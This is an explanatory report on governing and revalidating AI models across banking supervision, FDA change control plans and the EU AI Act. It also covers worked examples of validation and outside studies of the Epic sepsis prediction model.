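| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods, including some that rely on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules without an underlying theory |
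| Review | Every model at least once a year | No set interval |
| Force | Supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, called for a review of each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", to check whether the model was working and whether its existing validation was enough. The review could simply confirm earlier work, and the agencies did not ask for a full validation every year. They considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at some fixed interval, and they also wanted banks to validate material changes.

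The OCC had already begun to relax its approach to smaller banks in 2025, when it said the guidance did not require community banks (those with less than $30 billion in assets) to validate their models annually. It also promised not to give these banks negative feedback solely because of how often or how widely they validated, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

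Under SR 26-2, the timing of validation depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. A bank may reopen a model when its performance falls outside the bank's limits, when the market changes, or when someone wants to use it for another product. Without a yearly validation date, the bank depends on somebody noticing one of these changes.

The agencies also state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow SR 26-2. In a footnote, they add that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

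The main argument for the looser text is that banks and their models differ too much for one routine to suit them all. Suppose a bank has ten validators and 400 models, and each yearly review takes one validator a week. At 45 working weeks a year, the reviews take up 400 of the team's 450 weeks, leaving little time to examine the few models that could do serious damage. But SR 11-7 allowed a review to be brief, so such a bank could have shortened the reviews of its minor models without dropping them.

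Banks also say that unclear rules delay useful technology. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) argued that clarifying the guidance would reduce barriers to adopting AI, although it considered the 2011 text an effective foundation. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* contrasts the old concern about using bad models with a new recognition that not using models is also risky. For instance, a bank that spends a year approving a better fraud detector keeps losing money to fraud in the meantime.

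The strongest argument against the change is that it may weaken validators' influence inside the bank. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could once warn colleagues that an examiner might object. Under SR 26-2 that warning carries less weight, so managers may find it easier to overrule the validator. Supervisors can still step in over unsafe practices, but perhaps only after the bank has relied on the model for some time.

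Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has raised a broader version of this concern. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that she asked the three agencies to rescind policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers. She said the policies would leave banks more exposed to cyber threats.

It is hard to tell how much protection banks lose without the yearly review. The agencies based both texts on supervisory experience, and neither gives figures on how many faults those reviews found. Requiring a short yearly check for material models only seems a reasonable compromise, and SR 26-2 does not stop a bank from adopting one.

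### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces content such as text, or agentic AI, which can take actions with some independence. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly evolving, but still expect a bank to use its existing risk management to decide what controls these systems need. Other AI models remain within the guidance, so it would cover the car-loan score but not a chatbot that explains the bank's decision to the applicant.

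American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the exclusion for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems themselves. The magazine's other article is more favourable, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for a fixed framework and that banks' other legal duties still apply. Both views can be right, because a bank still has to control its chatbot but has less help in deciding what counts as adequate validation.

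When they issued SR 26-2, the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were already asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. By October, examiners were also asking how banks limited, tracked and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

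On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the framework shows banks what examiners may look for. The OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when a system can give different answers to the same question, or when a new prompt or vendor update changes its behaviour. A bank may not know about an update if the vendor doesn't announce it.

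The OCC's framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the top tier is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances, and the bottom tier is for tools under human control that don't expose customer or financial data. Technical complexity matters less than these factors. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an OCC example in which a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

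Steptoe also notes that a system's risk can change when the bank gives it more authority or access to customer data, even if the model stays the same. If the car-loan bank lets its chatbot change repayment dates as well as explain them, it should examine the chatbot again.

### The United Kingdom's principles and what firms understand

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in May 2023. It took effect a year later for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. As in the United States, banks have to identify and rate their models, validate them independently and monitor them in use.

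As published, SS1/23 was firmer than SR 26-2 in some respects. The PRA expected each bank to make a senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk, and to assess itself against the principles at least once a year. That yearly assessment covers the bank's system of controls, unlike the American review of every model. SS1/23 also included models with qualitative outputs, so it could cover language models. It contained no promise to refrain from criticising banks that didn't follow it.

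Good principles are harder to apply when firms don't understand the systems they use. In a survey of AI in UK financial services, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, 46% of responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. Outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses, up from 17% in the 2022 survey, and firms said they understood these products less well than models they had built themselves. Because firms judged their own understanding, the survey may well have overstated it.

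## Medical devices and the EU AI Act: deciding in advance which changes reopen an approval

Under SR 26-2, an American bank decides for itself when a changed model needs a new validation. A medical device maker has less freedom, because it generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device in the United States, and again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

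That works for a hip implant whose design stays the same for years, but badly for an AI model that its developers want to retrain every few months. If the FDA reviewed every version from scratch, improvements would be delayed, but if it reviewed only the first, doctors would soon be relying on the approval of a model that nobody uses any more. American and European lawmakers reached much the same compromise. The maker describes its future changes when it first seeks approval, and can then make those changes without asking again.

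### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 version has the same three parts and describes them at length. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

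The description has to be specific, because reviewers could not assess a promise to "improve the model with new data". The FDA therefore recommends including only a limited number of changes that the maker can test. For each one, the maker states how often it expects to make the change, whether a person or the software itself will make it, and whether it will apply to every copy of the device or vary from one hospital to another.

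The maker sets out in the protocol how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a model finds 92% of cases and the protocol allows a fall of up to 2 percentage points. Four updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but the last would find only 86% of cases. A comparison with the original would stop the second update, which would find 89%.

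The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It also covers how they affect the device's other software and its hardware. For example, if a retrained model flags twice as many scans as urgent, another function that sorts the radiologist's work list may stop being useful.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can take action such as seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

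### New scanners inside the plan, children outside it

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays. In the tests the FDA reviewed, the software found 92% of collapsed lungs on images from two makes of X-ray machine. The company expects hospitals to buy other makes, so its plan includes retraining the model on images from those machines. The FDA lists new makes and models of imaging equipment among the changes that may suit a plan.

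The protocol might require 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs from the new machine, taken at hospitals that supplied no training data. The retrained model passes if the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is above 88% and its rate on the two older makes falls by no more than 2 percentage points. A real protocol would also limit false positives.

The retrained model finds 372 of the 400, or 93%, with an interval from about 90.5% to 95.5%. It passes on the new machine, but its detection rate on the older machines has dropped from 92% to 89%, so the update fails. If the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the update.

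The FDA allows a repeat test if the cause of a failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan, such as mislabelled test images. Some such limit is necessary because a company that could retest freely might eventually pass by luck. A model with a 5% chance of passing a test it should fail has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

Suppose the company finds mislabelled images, repeats the test and passes. It can then release the update without another FDA review, tell hospitals what has changed and keep the results on file. If it had tested only 100 images instead of the planned 400, it would probably have needed a new submission, even though the FDA had agreed to the change itself.

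Next, the company wants to offer the software for children. It needs a new submission for this, even though the retraining method could stay the same and an engineer might consider the change smaller than a new X-ray machine. The FDA authorised the software for adults, and it believes planned changes should generally stay within a device's indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients the device is for. It expects to find most changes to those indications too hard to judge in advance. Children's chests differ from adults' in size and proportions, so tests on adults can't show how often the software would miss a collapsed lung in a three-year-old.

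A plan can still cover a smaller group within the original population. For example, if the authorisation includes all adults, the company could plan to retrain on more X-rays of people over 80 once it has collected enough.

In the submission for children, the company summarises the changes it has made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of those changes again, and focuses on what has changed most.

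### Recalls and weak original evidence

A change plan depends on the quality of the first authorisation. If the original tests were poor, comparing later versions with the original won't reveal the problem. Recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product, give some idea of how often authorised devices turn out to have faults.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) examined 903 AI-enabled devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*. Devices with missing information about their supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The same seemed true of devices with incorrect-use problems, which had an estimated 3.33 times the hazard of recall, meaning the chance of recall at any given moment among devices not yet recalled. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one.

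An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found that recalls were uncommon but clustered soon after authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of 950 devices, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events, and that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

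Early recalls suggest that many of these faults were present from the start, since drift usually takes time to develop. However, many AI devices are recent, so there has been little time to observe late recalls. A maker may also have done a study without reporting it, and a company that documents its studies poorly may be careless in other ways. The evidence supports better clinical testing before sale, but it can't show how many recalls such testing would prevent, or whether change plans make recalls more or less likely.

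Plans are harder to write when another company controls the change. A device might use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other firms build products, and the model's developer might update it without consulting the device maker. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own models. The FDA's paper asks for comments and sets no requirements.

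### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies a similar idea well beyond medicine. It places most duties on the provider, which is the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed, and then supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems include tools for sorting job applicants, as well as many medical devices. Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider does this itself for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but medical devices generally need an outside assessor.

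Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a system changed in this way must go through a new conformity assessment, even if its current user keeps using it and nobody resells it.

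Article 43(4) also has an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A model that engineers retrain by hand every six months may not "continue to learn" in this sense. But if the provider planned the retraining in the first assessment, the change falls outside the definition in Article 3(23) anyway.

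For the X-ray software, the American and European rules give similar results.

| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for a new make of machine, as planned | No new submission | Not a substantial modification |
| The same retraining, with fewer test images than planned | New submission likely | Substantial if it affects compliance |
| Use in children, outside the original approval | New submission | Substantial, because the intended purpose changes |
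| A minor bug fix with no effect on safety or performance | The maker documents it | Not a substantial modification |

The hardest part of applying the European definition is deciding when a change "affects" compliance. Suppose unplanned retraining raises a system's detection rate from 92% to 94%. On a strict reading, this affects compliance because accuracy is one of the requirements. On a looser reading, a change affects compliance only if the system might no longer meet a requirement. The strict reading would discourage small improvements, while the looser one would leave much to the judgement of a provider that wants to avoid another assessment. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and this seems the most important question for the Commission to settle in them.

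The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, gives providers more time to prepare. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

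Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although separate rules apply to public authorities. This gives a provider a reason not to update an old system, even when the update would improve it.

### When an integrator becomes the provider

Article 25 of the EU AI Act describes three ways in which a user, or an organisation that builds AI systems from other companies' parts, can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. Either can put its own name or trademark on the system. Either can make a substantial modification, as a hospital might by retraining X-ray software on its own patients' data in a way the maker never planned. Either can also give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, as a recruitment agency might by using a general chatbot to rank applicants.

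The new provider then needs evidence about a system it didn't build. The original provider must cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with its component suppliers about information and technical access. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. These rules should make it easier for an integrator to find out what has changed inside a component, but how much it learns will depend on what the parties count as necessary.

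Article 96 also calls for Commission guidelines on Article 25. For general-purpose models, which have separate rules, the Commission suggested a numerical test in July 2025. Under this test, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The test is easy to apply but a poor guide to risk in a particular pipeline, because editing a prompt uses almost no computing power and can still change the decision on every claim.

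### Monitoring and incident reports after sale

An approval that depends on planned changes also needs a way to detect unplanned ones. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can compare what the provider promised to measure with what it measured.

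Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. They must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

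The provider must also investigate, but before it informs the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. If engineers retrain a faulty model and keep no copy of the old version, it may be impossible to reproduce the error. They can often stop using the model and still preserve that version.

The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. Under the draft, indirect harm includes cases where a doctor chooses the wrong treatment after relying on a faulty AI analysis of a scan. But medical devices already have their own reporting rules, so Article 73 requires additional reports for them only when fundamental rights are breached.

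### Which old evidence survives a change

Neither regime gives a general method for deciding, after a change, which evidence an organisation can keep and which it must collect again. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) addresses the philosophical side of this problem. It treats the case for using a system as a chain of links, each leading from something people observed to something they want to claim. At both ends of each link, an auditor records the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period.

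An update reopens only the links whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. An organisation can often keep its task definition, rules for choosing test cases, reference answers, scoring method and evidence about unchanged parts of the work. It needs new evidence about a model's outputs if the model has changed materially.

Reynolds illustrates this with invented results from a law firm that uses AI to draft research memos, which a lawyer then checks. The firm tolerates serious defects in at most 3% of the final memos. On questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable, one of 200 final memos has a defect. With so few cases the true rate could be higher, but the upper confidence bound is 2.35%, so the result supports using the system for these questions. On questions about notice periods, 18 of 200 memos have defects and the lower bound is 5.9%, so the firm can't rely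 on the system for them. The firm can reuse its questions and reference answers to test the next version of the model, but it has to measure the defect rates again.

A system can also be unreliable even when each of its parts is sound. Reynolds cites legal research tools whose sellers advertised them as free of invented content because they drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later found invented content in more than 17% of queries to two of these tools. The databases may have been reliable, but nobody had shown that the tools' answers were faithful to them.

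Zhao (2026) goes further in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, an engineering proposal that tries to automate the work with machine-readable safety claims for datasets, models and whole systems. Each claim has six parts: a standard name for the property, a plain description, the measure, its value, a link to the evidence, and the context in which the claim holds. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the file that the developers tested, so a program can tell if someone has replaced it.

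Rules then combine the claims. In Zhao's main example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%. Its developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%, and a weighted average gives 92% for the combined collection. When something changes, the program uses a map of dependencies to recheck only what depends on it, and reuses stored results for the rest.

The rules need as much scrutiny as the claims. An accuracy of 92% describes the documents, not the answers users receive. If half of users' questions draw on the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers is 87.5%. In another example, Zhao combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and gives the pair the lower score as a cautious estimate. But 0.6 would be the best case for a pipeline that works only when both models are right. If the models never err on the same input,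 both are right only 40% of the time.

Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept and Reynolds uses a hypothetical law firm, so neither has yet shown that their proposal saves work or catches faults in a real organisation.

### Replacing the first of two models

The insurer's pipeline shows how both proposals could help or go wrong. Suppose the insurer keeps its fraud model unchanged but replaces its rented language model with a newer one that records the cause of damage correctly in 99% of claims instead of 97%. The old language model left the cause blank when a claimant's account was vague, and the fraud model had learned that blanks often indicated fraud. The new language model fills in the most likely cause instead.

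| Fraudulent claims in a month | Number | Flagged with old language model | Flagged with new language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear account, cause filled in by both models | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| Vague account, cause left blank by old model | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 120 |

The first model has improved and the second hasn't changed, but the pipeline now catches 60% of the fraud instead of 80%, well below the insurer's acceptance criterion of 75%. The clerks might not notice. If false positives fall from 490 to 400, they receive 520 files a month instead of 650, and the share that is fraudulent falls only from 25% to 23%.

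The old test results would also be misleading. With the old language model, the fraud model flagged 100 of the 130 fraudulent claims that had a cause filled in, or 77%. Every record now has a cause, so an analyst might apply that rate to all 200 claims and predict that the pipeline will flag 154. That would meet the criterion. Adapted to this case, the calculation that Reynolds recommends is:

P(flag | new model) = Σ P(flag | record type, new model) × P(record type | new model)

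The sum is over the types of record, which here are those with a blank cause and those with a cause filled in. The insurer has measured a 77% chance of a flag for filled-in records from the old language model. It needs the chance for filled-in records from the new model, which is lower, at 60%, because those records now include the vague accounts.

Under Reynolds's rule, the insurer has to test the new language model because the object has changed. It also has to retest the unaltered fraud model, because that model's inputs now come from a different source. It has to check at least a sample of the clerks' work, since a blank field may once have prompted them to read the papers more carefully. It can keep the acceptance criteria, the outcomes of past investigations and the test that repair estimates arrive in pounds.

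Other evidence is harder to classify. The test of how the software handles timeouts appears unaffected by the new language model until someone notices that the model is slower. The rule therefore depends on people who know the pipeline well enough to list its assumptions and who don't gain from leaving one out.

Zhao's program would recheck the fraud model only if its map linked that model to the language model. If the developers had tested the fraud model on a stored table of last year's records and attached the result only to the fraud model's file, the program would reuse the old result because that file hasn't changed. Even with the right link, combining the component scores could hide the fault. The language model's score has risen from 97% to 99%, and the fraud model's stored score is still 80%. Multiplying or averaging the two would suggest that the pipeline had improved, while taking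 the lower score would suggest no change.

The context part of Zhao's claims could record that version 1 of the language model produced the fraud model's test records. A program could then detect the mismatch as soon as version 2 arrived, and it should require a new test of the whole pipeline, not just a recalculation from old scores. Reynolds likewise argues that a more detailed description of the point where two links meet can turn a hidden fault into a visible mismatch.

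For that new test, the insurer could run last year's claims through the new language model and the existing fraud model, and would find that about 40 known frauds a month now score below 70. It would still need its random sample of low-scoring claims to learn whether the new pipeline catches frauds that the old one missed. The insurer could then retrain the fraud model on the new records, or instruct the new language model to leave the cause blank when an account is vague. Either repair changes the pipeline again, so the insurer would have to rerun last year's claims before release.

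## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals and outside researchers re-examine a vendor's tool

The insurer can rerun last year's claims before it changes its pipeline. Hospitals can similarly test a model that scores patients by running it on past records. But hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems when almost all the evidence for it came from Epic.

Epic makes the electronic record system that hospital staff use to look up test results and order drugs. It held 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In 2018 it released a model that uses these records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals that already used Epic could turn the score on without bringing in another supplier.

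Hospitals had clear reasons to want the Epic sepsis model. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have sepsis, and its early signs are vague. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis.

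Version 1 of the model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item it reads from the record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The weights are the same in every hospital. The score updates every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the threshold at which staff receive an alert.

Epic built and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. An early outside test, the preprint *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), found the model moderately accurate across five hospitals and better than the warning score they already used. But the model did not run in those hospitals' emergency departments, where many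 cases of sepsis begin.

### What an AUROC measures

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 8 and 3, and three patients without it have scores of 6, 4 and 1. Matching each patient who has sepsis with each one who doesn't gives six pairs. The score of 8 is higher than all three scores in the group without sepsis, while the score of 3 is higher than only one. The model has ordered four of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.67.

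An AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, so it is useful for comparing two models on the same patients. But a nurse deciding how far to trust an alert needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. A hospital also needs to know the model's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it doesn't flag.

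### The Michigan study of 2021

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

Michigan Medicine sent an alert when a score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic suggested, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. The study's figures give these results:

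| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have needed to assess about eight people to find one with sepsis.

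Many of the septic patients the model flagged were already receiving treatment. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so roughly one alert in 38 might have improved a patient's care.

The other alerts burdened staff. A clinician told MedCity News (2021) that the record system seemed to flag a patient as possibly septic two or three times a day. One flagged patient had a lung disease that made him short of breath and raised his heart rate. The clinician thought the warnings distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

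The study's researchers worked at a hospital that used the model, so they had its scores and the patients' outcomes. For other hospitals, the study was an outside report.

### When sepsis begins

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, described two problems with Epic's approach in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict whether and when clinicians will notice sepsis.

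The Michigan team instead used a definition of sepsis closer to the federal agencies' definitions, and left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

Whether an alert counts as a success can depend on which event it is timed against. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, and then antibiotics. The model receives the antibiotic order, and at 10:30 its score jumps above the threshold. At noon the patient's kidneys begin to fail, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The alert came 90 minutes before the patient met those criteria, but half an hour after the doctor's first order.

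Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this effect, again at Michigan. They took the scores that version 1 had given about 77,000 adults in ordinary use and changed only the cut-off time. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
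| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The first figure looks excellent and the last is close to guessing, though all the figures come from the same model at the same hospital. The researchers suspected that the model's predictions reflected doctors' own suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered. Version 1 did use antibiotics as an input. A late alert may still remind a busy team about a patient, but it doesn't give hospitals the early warning they wanted.

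Version 1 also worked better in some hospitals than in others. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, researchers compared its performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other illnesses in people who are already very sick.

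### Version 2

Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022, about a year and a half after the Michigan study. The company recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis.

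Both changes addressed weaknesses that outside researchers had pointed out, although this doesn't prove that the criticism led to the changes. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model. That fits the age of the training data, because Sepsis-3 dates from February 2016, but the definition was already two years old when Epic released version 1.

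Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs a patient has received. Because the inputs still include drugs, researchers had to check again whether the model was relying on doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

Sepsis-3 doesn't remove this problem, because researchers usually identify sepsis by looking for signs of failing organs together with a culture order and antibiotics, which they treat as evidence of infection. If a patient has sepsis that nobody suspects or treats, the records show no case, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm.

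The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Clinicians reading a case may act sooner than they would on a crowded ward, but the gap is large. A model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 onset could still be late by these clinicians' standards.

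### Testing a model silently

A hospital can run a model silently, scoring real patients without showing staff the scores. Because staff can't follow a bad score, automation bias can't affect care or distort the test.

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, trained version 2 of the Epic sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own past patient encounters before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues then compared the model's scores, which clinicians did not see, with what happened in 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, using three definitions of sepsis.

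| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A salesperson could quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85, and both would be describing the same scores for the same patients.

The choice of patients matters just as much. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and many of these patients were easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

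The check for doctors' suspicions gave a mixed result. For Sepsis-3, accuracy did not fall when the researchers kept only the scores from before an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, another blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

### The four-system validation of 2026

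The largest test of version 2, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026), covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 study, and Singh worked on both, so the better results for version 2 came partly from people who had criticised version 1.

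Each system had trained version 2 on its own patients. To compare the four, the researchers looked for the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
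| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The scores also aren't probabilities, so a score of 37 doesn't mean a 37% chance of sepsis.

Version 1 triggered the alerts at all four systems before the change. Afterwards, version 2 triggered them, while version 1 kept calculating scores that staff didn't see. This let the researchers compare the two versions on the same patients in the same months.

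On these patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the system, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Without the parallel run, a reader might have compared version 2's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 and overestimated the improvement. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2021 study included only admitted patients, while the 2026 study also included people who visited the emergency department and went home.

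Staff saw version 2's alerts, which could have biased the comparison. An alert could have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders would help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, making the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

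Version 2 also passed the test that version 1 had failed at Michigan. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model detected, the median warning time before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

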